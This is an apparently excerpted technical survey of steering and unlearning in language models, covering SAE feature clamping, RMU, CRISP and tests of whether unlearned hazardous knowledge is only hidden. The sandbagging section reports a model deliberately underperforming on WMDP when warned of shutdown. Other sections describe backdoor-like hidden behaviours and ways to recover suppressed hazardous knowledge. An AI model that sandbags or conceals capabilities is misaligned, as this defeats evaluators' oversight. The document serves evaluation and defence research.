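Some tests can make steering look more successful than it is. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* rescored a steering method with a measure that allows for the different ways a model can word a refusal. The method's measured success rate fell from 75% to 28% on one model and from 95% to 46% on another, and the layer that had seemed best was worse than earlier ones. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. The MMLU losses in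 Phi-3 Mini may therefore understate how much worse it had become at ordinary writing.

### Revealing deliberate underperformance

A model might answer badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, when it is tested for dangerous abilities. If some feature represents the intention to underperform, turning that feature down might reveal what the model can do.

*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* reports a small test of this idea on Llama 3.3 70B. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. With a neutral prompt, the model answered 58.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. When the prompt warned that a competent model would be shut down and told it to get as many wrong as possible, accuracy fell to 15.6%. The researchers then steered with 15 SAE features, each at four strengths. Five seemed related to deception or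 testing, five to expertise or accuracy, and five to neither. They measured

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Turning down a feature for word problems about random selection, which the researchers had included as an unrelated feature, gave the highest recovery, at 26.3%. Turning down a feature labelled as intentional misrepresentation of one's abilities gave 24.7%, and turning up a feature for Japanese emoticons gave 21.8%.

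Even these modest figures overstate how well the method worked. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would score 25%, which counts as a recovery of 22%. The highest steered accuracy across 60 settings was only about 27%, which is within the noise of guessing. Steering most likely disrupted the model's avoidance of the right answers without restoring its ability to give them.

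Telling the model in the prompt that it was in real use and need not worry about being shut down recovered 83.3%. This shows the knowledge was still available, but an instruction in the prompt had caused the underperformance, so another instruction could cancel it. A model that underperformed because of its training might ignore such a statement, or treat it as further evidence of a test.

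## Unlearning a subject by suppressing its features

The sandbagging test was meant to bring out knowledge that a model was withholding. A developer may instead want a model to stop showing any knowledge of a subject, however a user asks. Changing a trained model in this way is called unlearning.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define perfect unlearning by comparison with a model that never saw the texts it is meant to forget:

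p_u = the p that minimizes D(p, p*)

p* stands for the output probabilities of a model retrained from scratch without those texts, and D is any measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so developers try to approximate p* by modifying the existing model.

Unlearning has two aims. If the subject is economics, the changed model should be as bad at explaining inflation as a model never trained on economics, and as good as before at history, algebra and everything else. Either aim is easy to achieve alone, because making the model output gibberish achieves the first and leaving it unchanged achieves the second.

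Ren and colleagues also distinguish methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress it, so that the model still has the knowledge but doesn't reveal it in its answers. They class editing SAE features as suppression. A law that gives people a right to erasure may require removal, whereas suppression may be enough for a company that wants to stop its chatbot from answering dangerous questions.

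### Measuring what a model forgets and keeps

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test used in the sandbagging experiment, partly to measure forgetting. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biology (1,273), computer security (1,987) and chemistry (408). Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote proxy questions about closely related background knowledge and left out anything sensitive. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help an attacker, since it may know the background without being able to use it.

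Researchers mostly use MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to measure what a model retains after unlearning. MMLU and the test of the forgotten subject both offer four options per question, so chance level (the score from random guessing) is 25%, which is the target for the forgotten subject. A score far below 25% would indicate that the model still has the knowledge, because it could not avoid the right answers so consistently without it.

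Guessing also inflates ordinary scores. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

The small Google model Gemma 2B scored 44% on the biology questions, which by this formula implies knowledge of about a quarter of the answers. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used a stricter test in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They asked each question with its options in all 24 possible orders, and the model was right every time on only 172 of the 1,273 questions. They measured forgetting on those 172, because a question can show that knowledge was removed only if the model had it to begin with.

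### Finding the features and reversing them

Farrell and colleagues started with two collections of text, a forget set about the subject and a retain set about other things. They ran the model and its SAE on both and recorded how often each feature was active. They discarded every feature that was active too often on the retain set, for example on more than 1% of tokens, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the forget set. They chose the features at the top of the list to suppress.

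Suppose the subject is economics again. A feature for interest rates might be active on 3% of tokens in economics textbooks and 0.1% elsewhere, so it would stay on the list. A feature for percentages might be active on 8% of tokens in the textbooks and 4% elsewhere. It is more common in economics than the first feature, but the filter discards it because the model also uses it for other subjects.

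The researchers then clamped the chosen features to a fixed value, but only at tokens where they were active. In a text about gardening, the economics features should be inactive, so the model should run as usual.

In the toy example, clamping the feature to zero gives (1.1, −0.2, 0), which still extends 0.5 in the feature's direction. Clamping it to −3 gives (−0.7, −2.6, 0), which extends 2.5 in the opposite direction. An SAE of this kind never produces negative values, so a negative clamp does more than switch the feature off.

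Setting a feature to zero did not remove the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues showed this in Gemma 2B with a feature that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature at zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99, and values down to −5 changed very little. That probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and at around −18 to −20 the model chose a particular wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. By then, prediction error on ordinary web text had barely risen, and scores on unrelated MMLU questions held up as far as −30.

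Zeroing a feature may fail partly because it leaves a component behind, as in the toy example. Other features and the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture may also carry the same information, and editing one feature doesn't change them.

Negative clamping doesn't look much like forgetting. A model that had never read about bats would be unsure, but the clamped model was confidently wrong, and it answered incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer options.

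Another of the paper's experiments raises a similar doubt. The researchers still used the chosen biology features to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen features. This made unlearning much less effective on the newer Gemma 2 2B, so the biology directions mattered in that model. On the older Gemma 2B, unlearning worked as well as before. The biology features there seem to have mainly determined when to disrupt the model, and any large push was enough to disrupt it.

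### Scrambling the activations instead

Li and colleagues published their own unlearning method along with WMDP, and it has become the usual standard of comparison. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) uses no SAE. It retrains some of the model's weights so that texts about the forgotten subject produce useless activations. The loss has two parts:

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set

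retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h(t) is the activation of the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the activation of an unchanged copy at the same layer. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the target's length.

If u = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and c = 10, for example, the target is (6, 0, 8). A token from the forget set with the activation (2, 1, 0) contributes 16 + 1 + 64 = 81 to the forget loss. All tokens in the forget set have the same target, so as training moves their activations towards it, the later layers have less information to distinguish these tokens. The retain loss keeps the activations of retained tokens close to their original values. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for one of their models, so a shift of 0.1 in one number of a retained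 activation adds 12 to that token's loss.

The random direction simplified an earlier version of the method, which pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that the earlier version worked by making the activations longer, not by pushing them in that direction. The choice of direction may still matter, since *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that this kind of misdirection can bring out controllable side behaviours.

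Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and computer security in three open models. The table gives accuracy before and after, in percent.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
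| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

In the first three rows, scores on the hazardous questions fell most of the way to chance, and general knowledge dropped by one or two points. But two of the three models also lost all their measurable knowledge of ordinary virology, and all three lost much of their knowledge of how to keep computers secure. These losses barely change the overall MMLU score because it averages 57 subjects, so losing 26 points in one subject lowers it by less than half a point.

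The SAE method of 2024 did slightly worse than RMU. Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. This could lower the biology score about as much as RMU did, but the model lost more accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions. Prediction error on web text, their other measure of side effects, rose less than with RMU. They concluded that either SAEs or the way of editing them would have to improve a great deal.

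After RMU, Gemma 2B picked option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. Such a model scores near chance because it has mostly stopped choosing between the options.

### Clamping less often

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) thought Farrell's rule intervened too often. The rule clamped a feature whenever the feature's value was above zero, and they found that features often had small nonzero values. They tried two changes on Gemma 2 2B, using a public SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 7.

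The first, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly so that weak activations no longer trigger the clamp. Its best version monitors five features and clamps them to −300. The second, Refusal Clamp, monitors ten biology features. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it clamps a different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500.

To compare methods with a single number, Khoriaty and colleagues first correct each score for guessing:

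R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25)

R is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives, capped at 1. The final score, which they call alignment, is

alignment = R on the general test × (1 − R on the hazardous test)

RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 58.6% to 31.5%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, R is 0.065 / 0.336 = 0.19. General accuracy didn't fall, so R for general knowledge is 1, and the alignment score is 1 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.81.

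| Method | WMDP biology | Four MMLU subjects | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

Refusal Clamp has the highest score, but the gap is too small to mean much. The general test has only 725 questions, so chance alone could move its R by about 0.06. The table also lists each method at its best settings. The experiment does show that clamping can roughly match RMU on this measure, with more forgetting and more collateral damage. That improved on the 2024 result.

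The reason Refusal Clamp works is less clear than its name suggests, because pushing a refusal feature far below zero should make a model less likely to refuse. When attacked with text optimized to extract an answer, the model produced gibberish. The most likely explanation, which also fits the older Gemma model, is that the biology features detect the subject and a huge edit then disrupts the model's computation. That may be acceptable to an operator who only wants the model not to answer questions on a subject, but a probe that triggers a refusal would do the same job and give the user a readable reply.

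### At run time or in the weights

Clamping happens at run time and leaves the weights unchanged. Users of a company's service can't switch it off, because they only send and receive text. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the clamp, and the model will answer as it did before. Khoriaty and colleagues call removing such an edit trivial, and Farrell and colleagues recommend their method only for models that users reach through a company's servers.

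RMU changes the weights, so a person who downloads the changed model has no separate intervention to turn off. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) set out to change the weights too, but using SAE features. They use the SAE to guide a short period of further training, and the finished model runs without it.

CRISP selects features in two steps. It first takes those with the largest difference between the number of tokens they are active on in the forget set and the number in the retain set. It then drops those with a low ratio of total activity in the forget set to total activity in the retain set. Suppose an interest-rate feature is active on 4,000 tokens of economics text, the forget set, and 100 tokens of other text, the retain set, with total activity of 12,000 and 200. The difference is 3,900 and the ratio is 60. A feature for numbers might be active on 9,000 and 5,000 tokens,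 with total activity of 18,000 and 12,000. Its difference of 4,000 is slightly larger, but its ratio is only 1.5, so CRISP would drop it.

Training then uses LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, to minimize a weighted sum of three losses. The first is the average value of the selected features on the forget set, plus a small penalty on the activity of all features on that set. The second, as in RMU, keeps activations on the retain set close to those of the original model. The third does the same for 20 short, harmless explanations of basic ideas in the field, so the model can still write proper sentences about it.

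The results for biology are below. Fluency is a language model's grade from 0 to 2 for text on related subjects.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| with RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| with CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B, unchanged | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
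| with RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| with CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP removed about as much of the targeted knowledge as RMU and preserved more ordinary biology knowledge in both models. Given a harmless opening about viruses needing host cells, Llama with RMU lapsed into strings of "is being" and "in is", while Llama with CRISP continued with a sensible sentence about viral proteins.

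The advantage was smaller on computer security. Gemma 2 2B answered only 33.9% of those questions correctly before unlearning, so it had little to forget, and differences of a point or two on the matching general test amount to one or two questions out of about a hundred. Ashuach and colleagues also combined all their measures into an overall score. CRISP scored higher than the other unlearning methods in all four WMDP comparisons, though RMU scored higher at making Llama 3.1 8B forget Harry Potter. The overall score isn't much use for judging whether unlearning was worthwhile, because a model that has unlearned nothing can score higher than one that has. On computer security, the unchanged Gemma model scored 52.6 and the CRISP version 49.0.

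CRISP's success is a little surprising. Feature values can't be negative, so its first loss can only push the selected features towards zero, and clamping features to zero had no effect in Farrell and colleagues' experiments. CRISP probably works partly because it suppresses features at several layers, so later layers are less able to make up for what earlier ones lost. Training probably also helps because it changes how the model computes its activations, whereas clamping subtracts one component and leaves every other trace of the subject intact.

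Before releasing a model treated this way, a developer has to merge the LoRA additions into the weights. If they come as a separate file, a user can leave them out, and the protection is no better than a clamp. Even after merging, the model may still contain the knowledge, and Ashuach and colleagues don't guarantee its removal.

### Forgetting one person

Everything so far concerns broad subjects, but a request under privacy law may be much narrower, such as forgetting one person. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that ordinary SAEs are badly suited to such narrow requests because of how they learn.

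An SAE learns by reducing its reconstruction error. Under simplifying assumptions, that error is a sum over concepts:

reconstruction error = Σ Eⱼ × (1 − Cⱼ)

Here Eⱼ is the concept's energy, meaning how much it contributes to the size of the activations on average, and Cⱼ is the share of it that the SAE captures. The researchers measured a gap of about 329 to 1 in a small Qwen model between the dominant structure of ordinary text and what was distinctive about the texts to forget. With energies of 329 and 1, capturing another 1% of the background lowers the error by 3.29, while capturing the whole of the target lowers it by only 1. Training will therefore favour the background. (The measurement exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers removed the three strongest background directions from the target before measuring it.)

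Their solution, called SCALPEL, trains an SAE for the purpose. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, and fine-tuned small models on it so that there was something to forget. For each author they generated many rewordings of the same facts, with names, dates and titles unchanged. They then added a contrastive term to the SAE's usual loss:

loss for a token = −log( A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻) )

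A⁺ is the sum of e^(s/τ) over other tokens about the same author, where s is the similarity between their feature values and the current token's, and τ is a constant. A⁻ is the same sum over tokens from texts to keep. With one token of each kind and τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.18 if the similarity is 0.9 to the same-author token and 0.1 to the other, and 0.69 if both similarities are 0.5. Training therefore favours features that stay the same across rewordings of one author's facts and are inactive on everything else. The full version also divides the dictionary into one block for what all the texts share and another for what is particular to a target. Only features in the second block are candidates for editing.

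The edit subtracts α times each selected feature's contribution. In the toy example, α = 1 sets the feature to zero, and α = 3 subtracts 4.5 times the direction, which matches clamping the feature to −3. Unlike a clamp, the subtraction shrinks when the feature is weak. The researchers tried values of α as high as 32, so this method also relies on pushing features well below zero.

Each feature's score is its average activity on the target author divided by its average activity on the background. The best features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) averaged 1.9. The contrastive term raised this to 4.0, and splitting the dictionary raised it to 24.5.

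The next table shows the best margin each method reached during tuning. The margin is the average of the probabilities of correct answers for the authors to keep and for a held-out set, minus the probability of correct answers about the forgotten authors.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
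| Contrastive SAE, split dictionary | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

The improvement here comes entirely from the contrastive term, which brings SAEs level with RMU. Splitting the dictionary adds nothing to the margin, even though it made the features six times as selective. In the final tests, repeated with five random seeds, contrastive SAEs were competitive with RMU but not clearly better. The method also works at run time, so it has the same weakness as clamping when people can download the model. Zehavi and colleagues describe it as a filter, not as deletion, and name permanent changes to the weights as the next step. They have not yet tried the method on WMDP.

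### Subjects that share features

An invented author is unusually easy to remove from a model because no other fact depends on them, whereas real subjects overlap. Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of toxicology, the study of poisons, while keeping the model useful to doctors. The table gives invented figures for how often three features are active.

| Feature | Toxicology texts | Wikipedia | Medical texts |
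|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Dose | 6% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Liver | 3% | 0.1% | 3% |

If the retain set is Wikipedia and the cut-off is 1%, all three features pass the filter, so the edit suppresses them all. The model will then fail when a nurse asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take. If the retain set is medical texts, only the poisoning feature passes. The model keeps its medical knowledge, but it can also still answer every toxicology question that it can work out from what it knows about doses and livers. No cut-off avoids the problem, because some facts belong to both subjects. For example, doctors and toxicologists both have to know that too much paracetamol damages the liver.

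The virology scores after RMU are a real case of the first kind. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as their retain set, so training did nothing specific to preserve ordinary virology knowledge. They had collected general biology papers to use as the retain set, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because training on similar texts restored the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the way RMU pushes activations, which treats every feature alike, and proposes a version that changes only selected features.

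CRISP used general biology as its retain set, which may explain some of its lead over RMU. However, it was tested for nearby knowledge only on school and college biology. RMU also did tolerably well on college biology in Li and colleagues' experiments, but its performance on virology collapsed. The features that CRISP chose to suppress in Gemma 2 2B include one for vaccines and immunization, which few people would want a model to forget. Other features had labels that seemed unrelated to the subject. One labeled as being about flowers was also active on texts about viral replication, and one about financial crises was also active on reports of poisonings and terrorist attacks. CRISP's training suppresses such features only on texts like those in the forget set, and the retain loss protects them on texts like those in the retain set. If a question falls between the two sets, the features might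 or might not be suppressed.

Zehavi and colleagues found that the same features were selected for several of the authors to be forgotten, even though these authors were invented. Suppressing a feature to remove knowledge of one author might therefore affect what the model says about another.

Li and colleagues wrote 408 questions to measure hazardous chemistry knowledge but did not try to unlearn that knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. For subjects where defenders need the same knowledge as attackers, they suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. If unlearning changes the weights, the developer has to run two models to do this, but with a run-time edit the developer can run one model and switch the edit off for approved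 users.

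## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone or only hidden

Clamping a feature leaves the knowledge in the model, which is why a company can switch the clamp off for approved users. It is harder to tell whether methods that change the weights, such as RMU and CRISP, remove the knowledge or only stop the model from showing it.

A test score can't show whether unlearned knowledge is gone or only hidden. Suppose two models both answer 26% of a set of four-option computer security questions correctly. One never encountered the subject in training. The other learned it thoroughly, but later training made it pick option A whenever a question looks like it is about security. Disabling that behavior would make the second model's knowledge usable again, whereas the first model would have to learn the subject from scratch.

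Ren and colleagues' formal definition of unlearning also cannot distinguish suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge, because it only compares output probabilities. A model that suppressed its knowledge perfectly would have the same outputs as one retrained without the forgotten texts, so it would count as perfectly unlearned. Changing its weights or activations could still bring the knowledge back.

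Among the methods that their survey classes as meant to remove knowledge, the main family is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

loss = average of log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the original text y after the prompt x. Lowering the loss makes that text less likely. A logarithm has no lower limit, so cutting the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01, and training can go on pushing until it ruins the model. A variant called negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less as the probability falls. Relative to gradient ascent, the strength of its push is

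2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its original one, and β is a constant. With β = 1, the push starts at 1 and drops to about 0.02 once the text is a hundredth as likely as before.

Both losses depend only on output probabilities, so they do not favour erasing a fact over hiding it. Training can lower them either by erasing the fact from the layers that recall it or by adding a late step that keeps the model from writing it.

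### Tests that can tell the difference

A useful test would restore hidden knowledge but could not supply missing knowledge. Deeb and Roger proposed one based on retraining. Suppose a model appears to have forgotten a thousand facts about medieval towns. The testers retrain it on some of them and ask about the others, having chosen facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the founding dates of different towns. If the model starts giving the right dates for towns that the retraining left out, it must have had them all along.

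Retraining brought accuracy on such facts back to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on this line of research. The recovery would be somewhat lower after correcting for guessing. For example, it would be 79% if the model originally scored 60% on a four-option test.

Retraining can bring back some forgotten knowledge even when it doesn't involve the forgotten subject. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes *update-matched unlearning*, an addition to existing unlearning methods, and tests it against both harmful retraining and ordinary instruction training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In both cases, more of the forgotten knowledge came back without the addition. In one comparison, the addition reduced recovery for all four unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO, although retraining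 on a larger share of the forgotten material still brought more of it back.

The models with the addition also learned an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject, better than those without it, so they don't seem to resist relearning simply because unlearning damaged their ability to learn anything. Developers can therefore make unlearned knowledge harder to recover, though some of it can still be recovered.

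Researchers can also test for hidden knowledge using only text prompts, without changing the model. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models which had passed standard tests of forgetting revealed supposedly forgotten information when Microsoft researchers altered the questions and used strategic prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the information was recovered in up to 84.3% of tests, a worst-case figure rather than an average.

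How much unlearned knowledge a test recovers depends on how its questions are reworded. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compares unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. NPO and two related methods consistently did well on the standard questions but did not necessarily resist prompts written to recover the facts. Plain questions in other languages recovered much less than such prompts did in English. A developer who tested a model only with translations could therefore wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

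The remaining option is to inspect the model's internals. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method for monitoring fine-tuned models that could detect when three unlearned models were given material on subjects that unlearning was supposed to have removed. It detected 36% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, with few false positives. A model can recognise a subject without retaining facts about it, so detection alone is weak evidence that the knowledge remains. But steering based on the same method restored some of the dangerous knowledge in a model unlearned with RMU.

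*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reaches a similar conclusion about RMU. Undoing the method's disruption of the residual stream made the model mostly coherent again and recovered much of its hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. The rest may have been erased or hidden in some other way.

### Reading neurons by what they write

The neuron study by Shone and Dunlap, done in Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked inside a much larger collection of unlearned models. It relies on a different way of interpreting neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, and not only at what makes it active:

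feed-forward output = Σ aᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here aᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i on the input x, and dᵢ is a direction fixed by training. If a neuron's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and its activity is 2, it adds (1.2, 1.6, 0) to the stream. This is the same arithmetic as adding a steering vector, except that the model computes the strength from the input.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both on questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, so the neuron looks incoherent if judged only by its inputs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

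Facts are spread over many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that for 15 of the 18 facts researchers tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the fact. When they interfered with the neurons that helped the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. This mistake is closer to what one would expect from real forgetting than the gibberish some unlearned models produce.

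Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons for a safety task using the passages that activate each neuron most, an automatically written description of the neuron, and the words that the Jacobian lens links to its output. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picked the neurons. This method doesn't require labelled examples or training a dictionary or probe.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An operator who already has good labels should therefore still train a probe. The trained methods did not generally outperform the chosen neurons at steering.

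The researchers also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning seems to mostly reuse neurons whose functions were set in earlier training, so the neurons that change can offer clues to what the model has learned. They tested this on 68 fine-tuned models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 as controls. One model with a hidden behaviour would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and no prompt in the audit mentioned that year.

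Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the model's answers, and in 61% when it could also steer the model along the direction that fine-tuning had changed most. Adding neuron readings raised this by another 14 points, to 75%. With the neuron readings, it identified the Israeli food behaviour in all three attempts. Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, checking them against descriptions of each model's training.

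### Twenty-three models that were supposed to forget

Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to 23 public checkpoints trained to forget cybersecurity, using WMDP's questions on that subject. Some of these models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter from A to D.

The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. A model with no relevant knowledge should rank the correct answer first on about a quarter of questions, or somewhat more if the wording of the wrong answers makes them easier to rule out.

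This is good evidence that those 14 models had kept much of the knowledge, though not necessarily in a form they could use. Picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it unprompted, and carrying out an attack is harder than either.

Unlearning hid the models' knowledge in two main ways. With the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test, text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's internal computation. Shone and Dunlap call this "backdoor"-like, although the trigger is a whole subject rather than a secret phrase, and the hidden behaviour is failure. The model malfunctions on that subject as an unintended result of unlearning and isn't pretending to be ignorant.

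There is reason to expect training to produce a mechanism that recognises cybersecurity and disrupts everything that follows, because this lowers the benchmark score on the whole subject at once. Unlearning methods train on a collection of texts to forget, but the benchmark also covers facts those texts may not contain. If training erased only the facts in the texts, the model would still be able to answer many of the questions.

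The experiments on individual neurons support this account. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning moved some of the suppressed correct answers back to first place. That is roughly one in ten thousand of the 460,000 or so neurons in each model. In the other experiment, removing a single fact usually took between 44 and 273 neurons, so restoring a few dozen could hardly have rebuilt many separate facts from nothing. The change much more likely switched off something that was interfering with them.

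Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR interfered with the answer near the output. It seemed to form partway through the model's layers and then disappear in the last few. Neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active as before, and hundreds of times as active with TAR. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, but in these models both mostly blocked it near the output, which their loss functions allow.

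Two more methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's activations in a consistent direction whenever it processed cybersecurity questions. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the models ranked the correct answer first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. Before that, they could have passed for models that had lost most of the knowledge.

For that reason, the nine models that did not meet the probability test's standard can't be counted as successes. Recovering knowledge proves it was still there, but a test can also miss knowledge that remains. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide knowledge. This is well supported for cybersecurity in these open models, but less certain for other subjects or much larger models.

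### The part of an activation that a clamp leaves alone

Clamping SAE features has a similar weakness. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behaviour can return while the features stay clamped, mostly through the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

Knowledge about a subject can survive feature editing because people who edit features normally add the SAE's reconstruction error back unchanged. Any information about the subject in that error therefore still reaches the next layer.

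An operator watching the clamped features would see nothing wrong, because those features would have the values the operator had chosen. Discarding the dictionary's reconstruction error damages the model, and training a larger dictionary still leaves some error, so neither would solve this.

The result is stronger evidence that the model's answers can be controlled than that the model still has the knowledge. Someone who can freely change a model's activations may be able to push it towards a particular answer whether or not it knew that answer. But if a clamp leaves such routes open, the behaviour could return, so a developer needs to test the behaviour itself as well as the feature values.

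### Leaving the subject out of training

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the data used in pretraining, the long first stage of training, gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. If the weights never stored the knowledge, nobody can reveal it by switching off a clamp or undoing a disruption, and anyone who wants the model to have it must teach it to the model.

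Filtering also makes errors. Suppose a collection of 100 million documents contains 10,000 about a dangerous subject, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly discarding 1% of the others. The model will still train on 500 dangerous documents and lose about a million harmless ones. That loss is small overall, but it will be concentrated in neighbouring subjects. A filter meant to remove toxicology will discard far more medicine than poetry, so overlapping subjects are a problem for filtering too.

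The developer also has to choose which subjects to filter before training. If a new danger becomes apparent later, filtering means training again, whereas unlearning can start from the finished model. A filtered model lacks stored knowledge of the subject, but it may still be able to understand and use a document that a user pastes into the prompt or that it finds through a search.

It is also difficult to keep the knowledge available to approved users. A developer who wanted to control four subjects separately by filtering would need 16 models, one for each combination of subjects to include or leave out. Anthropic and its collaborators at AE Studio have tried to provide the same choice with a single model, using a method called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM).

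GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each category of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses). Training on text from one of these categories updates only the matching module, which the developer can later remove. If the method works as intended, removing the module also removes the knowledge, because the rest of the model never learned from that text.

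GRAM differs from finding features after training, when the model has already mixed the subject with others. Subjects can be hard to separate by then, as with the neuron that contributes "John" to the names of both a hacking tool and a Gospel. GRAM still depends on someone sorting the training text correctly, since text in the wrong category would train the wrong neurons. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production model, and is unsure whether it ever will.

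### When hiding knowledge may be enough

If users never get the weights, they can't retrain the model or reset its neurons, so hiding the knowledge from them may be enough. This argument works well against the neuron experiments but less well against Microsoft's, which used only prompts.

Users of a closed model can reword a question as often as they like. A company that relies on suppression therefore needs to test it against persistent users and add monitors that can catch the answers suppression fails to prevent.

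The reply also holds only if nobody trains the model further. If a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model, they can change its weights without seeing them, and even ordinary instruction training can bring some knowledge back. The company's own updates could have the same effect, so it would have to repeat the recovery tests after each one. Suppression also no longer protects the knowledge if someone steals the weights or the company later publishes them, because anyone with a copy can search it for as long as they like, and the company can't take the copy back.

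## Steering what a model investigates and concludes

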